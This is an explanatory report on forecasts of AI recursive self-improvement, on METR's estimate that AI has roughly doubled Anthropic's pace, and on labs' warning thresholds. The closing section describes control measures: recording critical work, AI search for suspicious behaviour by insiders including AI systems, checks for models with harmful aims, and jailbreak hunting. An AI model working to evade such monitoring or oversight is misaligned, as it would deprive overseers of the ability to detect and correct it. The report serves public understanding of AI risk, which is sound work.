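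Another reason is that adding AI researchers may speed up progress less than some forecasts assume. Chan and colleagues estimated that a company could run 20 million of them at once, and assumed that doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Naam disputes that assumption in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* In the experiments he reviews, more agents solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly and may disappear. In the clearest results for larger teams, the benefit appears to grow logarithmically at best, which would mean that going from a thousand agents to a million helps no more than going from one to a thousand.

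Naam admits that these experiments are imperfect and says he would like more data. A laboratory could also give its agents thousands of different projects, which would waste less effort than setting them all on one problem. Large teams of agents can also reach first-rate results. For example, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam replies that someone still has to measure how much the additional agents contributed.

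*Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent runaway progress. The more compute and agents a company adds, the more work it loses or repeats. The article draws on the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes further advances harder. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by Transformer, identifies data as one source of friction. AI can write many mathematics problems and keep those whose answers are verified, but it will probably need new methods to learn as much as people do from few examples.

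In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord studies intelligence explosions in the strict sense, with capabilities going to infinity. He shows that they are possible only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop, shrinks towards zero. If the first doubling of capabilities takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, the tenth has to happen in about 17 hours. If every new model takes at least a month to design, train and test, capabilities can still grow faster than exponentially, because each model can improve on the last by a larger factor, but they never reach infinity. Ord thinks a burst of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once companies could not shorten the generation time any further. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single large training run takes three months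 or more.

This result is weaker than it looks for forecasting the next few years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects growth to reach literal infinity, and he concludes only that such growth is somewhat less likely than the usual models imply. Even without reaching infinity, a laboratory that doubled its models' efficiency every month would make them about 4,000 times as efficient in a year.

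Ord himself forecasts "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Paul Christiano sees no evidence for a slowdown that soon. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told a Toronto audience that the current pace cannot last indefinitely, but that another ten years of progress before any slowdown is reasonably likely.

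The slowest step may be outside the laboratories. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did but will spread as earlier technologies did. Narayanan's conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) describes four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He expects the last stage to take decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. They took 40 years to learn to lay out the whole factory around the assembly line.

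Narayanan says his framework holds unless a discontinuity such as RSI occurs, a possibility he takes seriously but does not worry much about. His argument concerns what would happen after RSI, and therefore cannot show that RSI is far off. He says that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Adoption should also be quickest at AI companies, since they build and use the tools and can reorganise without waiting for customers.

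For 2027 to 2030, the gradualist view implies that models will keep improving quickly and at rising cost, while people continue to choose what to research. AI could still become far more capable this way. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published two of Naam's posts on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, but he wrote in his introduction to the first post that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without one.

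The strongest evidence against gradualists would be capability growth that keeps speeding up without a matching rise in compute. The closest evidence so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. In September, Naam argued that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this was a valid reading of the released models, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, but he thinks it is wrong if Anthropic's internal models are included.

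Gradualists can reply that part of the acceleration may have come from spending on compute. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. Anthropic also uses inference compute for programming, designing experiments and generating training data, and every leading company has enormously expanded its inference compute. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had found AI unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could rise further. A single doubling of the pace fits the gradualist view if the pace then levels off, but Naam would find it very hard to explain a second doubling that came sooner than the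 first without comparable growth in compute.

### The wrong path

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, does not believe that better language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and calls them "not a viable path" in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text learns too little about how the physical world works. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

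Neither statement is directly about RSI, because a system could fall well short of human intelligence in general and still be excellent at AI research. To rule out RSI, a critic also has to show that AI research requires the abilities that language models lack.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that a whole industry was building exercises to teach models how to use a web browser or Excel, skills that people pick up on the job. He argued that the exercises would be pointless if models would soon learn that way too, and that AGI was not imminent if they wouldn't. He also found it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to give machines that ability, when people had been trying for most of a century.

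Patel has since changed his mind. In November 2026, as Salvaggio reports, he predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of months away. In reasoning quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he points out that in about three years models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a problem that had carried a million-dollar prize. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models excel, because it rewards persistence and a talent for combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and because people can check the results. Models may still be poor at learning on the job, which was his earlier objection, but this matters less if AI research needs less of that ability than he had assumed.

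Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress to training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and he doubts that it extends to everything self-improvement would need. He also argues that a swarm of agents with the same training lacks variety, so the agents end up choosing similar tasks. He compares a closed loop of such agents to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. He says the loop needs diverse input, which is possible but quite different from having a swarm work on tasks that a computer can grade.

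If LeCun and Marcus are right, language models will keep improving through 2030 at the tasks companies train them for, people will still direct the research, and the next large advance will require a different kind of system. The clearest refutation would be a language model that produced a better successor by making all the research decisions itself. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are a partial refutation. Christiano argued in his Toronto lecture that October's AI-driven advances surpassed those of the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way, though he called it "messier" and more dependent on compute. Critics can answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check. But unless they name in advance a task that no language model will master, no success can prove them wrong.

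### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the computer scientist behind the ARC tests of machine reasoning, objects to the idea of an intelligence explosion itself. His essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* predates GPT-2, so it does not assess current systems. Chollet argues that intelligence is always fitted to particular problems, in a particular body and environment, so there is no all-purpose quantity that a machine could increase. He also argues that most of what people can achieve depends on things outside their brains, such as language, books, tools and other people, and that a gifted child who grew up without them would achieve little. In his view, a better brain alone would soon be limited by its surroundings.

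He adds that science is already a self-improving system, since it produces knowledge and tools that improve science itself. Far more people and money go into it than a century ago, yet in his view its progress has stayed roughly linear, because discoveries get harder, large fields are difficult to coordinate and newcomers need ever longer training.

The News India Times opinion column *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* makes a similar argument from the history of the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. The column concludes that intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, and that it cannot avoid slow steps such as cancer experiments on living systems,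 which take years to respond. But cost is a poor measure of the physicists' contribution, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, testified that without scientists there would have been no bomb. AI research also has faster feedback than medicine, since many small experiments produce results within hours or days.

Chollet is right that ability depends on surroundings, but it also depends on the brain: a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn algebra. An AI system also has surroundings to draw on, since it learns from much of what people have written, uses their tools and can share what it discovers with its copies. The comparison with science is less reassuring than it seems, because if science kept up a steady pace only because the number of scientists kept growing, AI systems that a company can copy by the million might make that workforce grow much faster. Whether this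 would be enough to speed up progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, so Chollet's argument is closer to Naam's than to LeCun's.

His view implies steady improvement through 2030 with no lasting acceleration. It would be wrong if a company's models improved faster and faster while its staff, its chips and its access to the outside world stayed the same.

Peter Bentley told Live Science that the much greater challenge is to build AI that can do the research for its own successors and overcome its dependence on human expertise and physical infrastructure. His stricter conditions for RSI also include better hardware and real-world testing, so a laboratory could automate all its software research by 2030 without proving him wrong.

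### Forecasts from wider groups

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that AGI exists. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also gives a figure for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions on general AI. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system must pass a set of mostly written tests and learn an old video game. The requirements for the "first general AI system" include assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

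| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
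| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Their median probability for that was 80%, so the date corresponds to a chance of only about 40% by 2050. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. All four forecasts predate October's mathematics results and METR's report on Anthropic, and none of them covers whether AI could build its own successor.

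*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had worked there before, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers explained that "some thinkers expect an intelligence explosion" and asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" They defined an explosion as AI developing better AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without people.

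Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described roughly the same path, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research on its own. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Still, 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

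Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. There were exceptions in both groups. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a researcher at one of the companies expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

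The participants offered several explanations for the split. Company researchers had watched models overcome one objection after another. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. One academic said that raising the subject could get a researcher labeled a crackpot. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies gain from exaggerating what their models can do. The interviews cannot show how much each of these contributes.

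Field and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. They invited 182 people, of whom only 25 (14%) took part, and they found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study provides no distribution of dates or probabilities to compare with Clark's.

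Its list of what would change people's minds has held up better. One participant at a large technology company would have taken the idea of an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating research ideas, especially in areas they had not trained on. A year later, results from TasteVal, the test that changed Clark's forecast, showed rapid improvement in a similar ability, though only on problems from AI development.

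### Definitions and beliefs

Some of the disagreement with the lab leaders is about definitions. Ball uses "weak recursion" for AI contributing to its own development and "strong recursion" for AI developing its successor on its own. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies but almost none of strong recursion, because he suspects that people still specify most of the tasks. Amodei's and Brin's statements about RSI fit the weak kind, and Naam agrees that weak recursion is under way. Ball thinks it could make capabilities rise faster over the coming year than ever before.

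It is harder to tell how much of the gap between Clark's 2028 and the expert panel's 2050 comes from different definitions and how much from different beliefs. Clark asks whether AI could do one job, building its successor. The panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, at a level that only a tenth of professionals reach. Metaculus has two questions that draw similar numbers of forecasters, and their medians are just over four years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much a stricter definition can matter. Even if the panel's definition added twice that, about 14 of the 22 years would remain. By this crude measure, beliefs account for more of the gap than definitions do. A firm answer would require asking the same panel Clark's question.

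The interviews support this reading. Field and colleagues gave every participant the same definitions, and company researchers and academics still disagreed about the path.

Naam's disagreement with Chan and colleagues is almost entirely about facts. Both ask whether better AI software can sustain its own improvement. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that put the strength of this feedback at 1.2 to 1.9 times the level needed, while Naam puts it at a tenth to a fifth of that level. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are closer to Naam. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further step costs more, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

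## How much AI speeds up AI research today

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which was then studying the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both estimates can be right, because a speed-up on a single task shrinks at each step between that task and a finished model.

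### From a faster task to a better model

If AI makes coding ten times as fast for a researcher who used to spend half her time on it, her uplift is only about 1.8 as long as she keeps to the same mix of work. But if she still spends half her time coding, she can produce ten times as much code and try many more ideas. The value of the extra code depends on how far it can make up for the reading and thinking that AI has not sped up. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (July 2026) models this with the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula that multiplies the two kinds of work together, each raised to a power equal to its share of her time. Ten times the code then gives an uplift of 10 to the power 0.5, or about 3.2.

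Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher: R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45. By this rule, if the company has no more chips than before, an uplift of 3.2 for every researcher makes R&D about 1.9 times as fast.

Faster R&D produces better algorithms sooner, but models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. The estimate implicitly assumes that better algorithms used to account for half to two-thirds of progress. On that assumption, R&D that is 1.9 times as fast makes capabilities improve about 1.5 times as fast.

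| What speeds up | Factor in this example | Why the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 | |
| A researcher's whole output | 3.2 | AI does not speed up the other half of her work |
| R&D on algorithms | 1.9 | Experiments need chips, and the company has no more of them |
| Capabilities | 1.5 | Part of the progress comes from training compute, which grows no faster than before |

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If every researcher kept her old mix of work, the acceleration would be only about 1.2.

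### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two Anthropic researchers they considered best informed about measuring acceleration.

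They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive (Ben Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

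The main published evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that. METR estimates overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled, but it gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times because the scores may be misleading in ways that the confidence interval does not cover.

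The finding surprised METR's staff, who had thought a marked acceleration unlikely. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so they reasoned that some other input would have to increase greatly. METR writes that most people on the project now believe the doubling is real, though the team still disagrees about it. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation because the investigators did not expect this result, but all of their internal data came from the company they were assessing.

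The estimate also depends on how one analyses the scores. METR tried different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks and left out certain models, and Lorica reports that the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version came out near 2. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

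Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 by another route. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimates that progress is still about 1.4 times as fast as before, a substantial acceleration. This is compatible with METR's confident finding that training compute did not start growing faster, because compute can grow in large steps without changing its average growth rate. With only a year of scores after October 2025, one large step can make the whole trend line look steeper.

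Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the only part of the analysis that Anthropic let METR publish, and METR has said the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

METR says its estimate may be too high or too low. It could be too high because METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and the index favours tasks with easily verified answers. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice. For example, growth in models' mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

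### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimated, partly by eliminating other explanations, that AI accounts for very roughly 80% of the present acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

The interviews support the same conclusion. Researchers in several areas told METR that AI had sped up their work a lot. One described finding promising directions only because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which work. The staff described AI mainly as an assistant, but reported early signs that it was contributing independently to several parts of the training process.

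Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If they did, the argument depends on what kept the acceleration going in 2026. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning on that point from the public version.

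An argument by elimination also needs a complete list of alternatives, and Dean Ball's point that Anthropic's inference compute has grown enormously is relevant here. If that compute counts as part of AI's contribution, since AI assistants need it to run, then the 80% includes gains from buying or renting more chips as well as from better models. The figure could therefore be correct and still overstate how strong the feedback loop is.

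### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages to redact. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and many of them did. The public version has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

Shlegeris's defence therefore depends on readers trusting evidence they cannot see. METR itself says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are unsure how to combine it. Publishing the full report would probably make the estimate easier to believe, but not much more precise.

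McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy on scaling, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He said the company was still weighing the pros and cons and promised its own analysis of the speed of progress "in the coming weeks".

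McCandlish's second reason is a good reason to hide techniques that a rival could copy, but it is less persuasive for figures that show only the size of the effect, such as the ratio between this year's gains in algorithmic efficiency and last year's. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report, but he supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

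Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its research rose through the year. In April, the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview put the speed-up "well short" of a sustained doubling and said it was concentrated in engineering. In August, the company's risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disputes part of that assessment and finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The system card for Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

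### Why Epoch's index shows no doubling

By contrast, the best score on Epoch's public index has risen by a steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If progress across the whole frontier had doubled in speed in October 2025, the best score would have been about 180 by September 2026.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's data included three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, which the report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Outsiders cannot test these models, so Epoch's index does not include them. METR says its figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it added data from new models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's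 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

That addition raised the estimate by only 0.2, so the newest models cannot account for most of the gap. Secrecy also hides an acceleration only temporarily. If companies always release a model six months after training it, the public curve steepens as much as the internal one, six months later. The public curve can stay straight while the internal one steepens only if the delay keeps growing.

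The choice of baseline probably matters more. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas Epoch follows the best model from any company. If a company gained 10 points a year while the frontier gained 15, and then sped up to 19, its own pace would have risen by a factor of 1.9, but the frontier's pace need not have changed. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which suggests that something like this happened. METR's possible explanations, according to Rodriguez, are that Anthropic was catching up or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

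If Anthropic was catching up, the doubling is weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement (RSI), because a company that is behind can adopt methods others have already found. AI might still have helped it catch up faster. Some public evidence also supports METR's position. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

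Together, the two measures support the view that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and its pace may well be close to double what it was. They support a much smaller speedup for the frontier as a whole, perhaps a factor of 1.4 at most so far. METR has published no comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so it is unclear whether their internal progress has sped up.

### Eight times as much code

Companies often report the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic said in its August report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase). But this share stops rising once AI writes nearly all the code, even if output keeps growing. According to Kwa, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then reached 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026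 and 8 times in the second, while the share had little room to rise.

Anthropic's reported eightfold rise is more informative, even though the company cautions that it overstates the true gain. In a note, Kwa calculates what the rise implies about a researcher's whole output. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.8, the square root of 8.

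That formula assumes a particular degree to which code can replace other work, so Kwa also tried a more general one with an additional parameter, the elasticity of substitution. The parameter is zero if the two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and high if one can easily replace the other. Kwa found that it hardly changes the answer:

| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster AI makes coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
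|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In every row, researchers produce eight times as much code. In the first, AI makes coding extremely fast, but researchers have little use for more code, so they spend most of their time on other work. In the last, AI speeds up coding much less, but more code is so useful that researchers spend almost all their time coding. Kwa rules out a strictly fixed ratio of code to other work, because researchers would then have had no reason to produce more than twice as much code, however fast they could write it.

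The rows agree partly by luck, because the effect of the elasticity nearly cancels out when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of *e*), and 8 is close to that. The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time that researchers used to spend on code. Kwa sets this share at half because that is roughly the median of what people he asked find reasonable. With 30%, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3.

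A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 study of open-source developers, ten completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the central estimate, a factor of 1.83, the eightfold rise becomes a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa applies this correction for length to a version of his model in which AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction.

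Researchers may also use AI to produce code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions a colleague who made a web page for following long agent runs, and a case where all of a project's statistics were redone for one sanity check. Some people may write more code because it has become fun. One reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong objected that making product ideas easier to test had not led to good ones more often. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but he says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

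By the same steps as in the earlier example, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up R&D by a factor of about 1.7 and capabilities progress by about 1.4. Kwa's data come from the second quarter of 2026, roughly the middle of the year over which METR measured an acceleration of 1.9. The code figures therefore fit the lower estimates better than the doubling. The actual acceleration could be higher, because Kwa deliberately assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made all other work 1.3 times as fast, his basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and the acceleration would be about 1.5.

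### What staff and developers report

The estimate of 12 came from informal polls on the company's Slack. It was the average for staff using the most capable internal model, and twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up an individual's work is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

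Cotra takes the number more seriously. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She reasons that doubling the pace of capabilities progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that researchers may now need an uplift of about 10, close to what staff members report.

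She means that it is as if a researcher could fit ten working days into one. That is more than the output of a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much speed by hiring, however many people it added.

The match between 10 and 12 depends on assuming an acceleration of 2. If the acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives a required uplift of only about 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is close to Kwa's estimate, and it would mean that the staff overstate the uplift by a factor of about four.

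Earlier surveys produced lower figures. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI multiplied their output by four. In a METR survey from May 2026, a wide range of engineers and researchers reported that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They put the multiplier for value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 for March 2027. The gain in value is smaller than the gain in speed partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time. Someone who finishes such a task 20 times as fast gains much less than 20 times the value.

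In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that the earlier staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

In a 2025 trial, METR decided at random which of their tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had slowed them down by about 20%. They used models from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some had little experience with AI, so the slowdown doesn't show how today's tools affect Anthropic's staff. The trial is still relevant because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

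Kwa writes that METR could not feasibly repeat the randomised trial with newer tools because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. Their reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools now help, but it also rules out the best way to measure how much. A trial limited to people still willing to work without AI would probably understate the effect, because those who gain most would be the least likely to take part.

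### Data that would settle the size

A company could get around this problem without asking anyone to give up AI. It could randomly assign some research projects to use its current model and others to use a model six months older, with similar staff and the same number of chips, and compare the results. This would show how much each new generation of models adds, though not the total effect of AI. The gain from each generation matters more for whether progress keeps speeding up.

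The most direct measure of acceleration in research would be a company's algorithmic efficiency, month by month. Larger training runs can inflate test scores but not this measure. Anthropic has historical data on it, which METR has seen. To isolate AI's contribution, a company would also have to publish how fast its research staff, experimental compute and inference compute grew over the same period. Growth rates alone would be enough, and they would reveal little about the company's methods.

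Knowing the training compute used for each model would help answer Ord's objection, by showing whether Mythos did better than expected for its size. Figures on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time between code and other work, now and before AI, would narrow Kwa's estimate. The same data from OpenAI and Google would show whether Anthropic was mainly catching up.

Meanwhile, outsiders can track Epoch's index. At its recent pace, the best score would rise by about 15 points over the next year. It would rise by about 21 points if the whole frontier moved 1.4 times as fast, and by about 30 if the pace doubled. A year of new releases should distinguish a 15-point rise from a 30-point rise, if companies don't hold back their best models for longer than they do now.

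## Whether the companies' own warning thresholds have been crossed

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, a decision it based on models it expects to build. A day earlier, the company had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes both documents and argues that both can be true, because the earlier statement is about a single model and the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

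OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research. By setting such a threshold, a company commits to extra precautions before commercial pressure makes the decision harder.

### What the thresholds measure

A model crosses the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to doing so.

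Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, regardless of what any single model can do. It defines this as making the progress of "two years at baseline" in one year. The company notes that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Doubling their productivity would make capabilities improve only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, by the rough formulas in the previous section.

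According to Zinner, Anthropic's baseline includes both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has made without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single jump from an unusually large training run would not be enough.

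Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to record its critical AI development work, which it calls having "eyes on everything", and to use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful aims. It wants its own testers to find more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

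The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D. The sign of this would be either a superhuman research agent or new generations of models being developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI has to tighten its security at High, and halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

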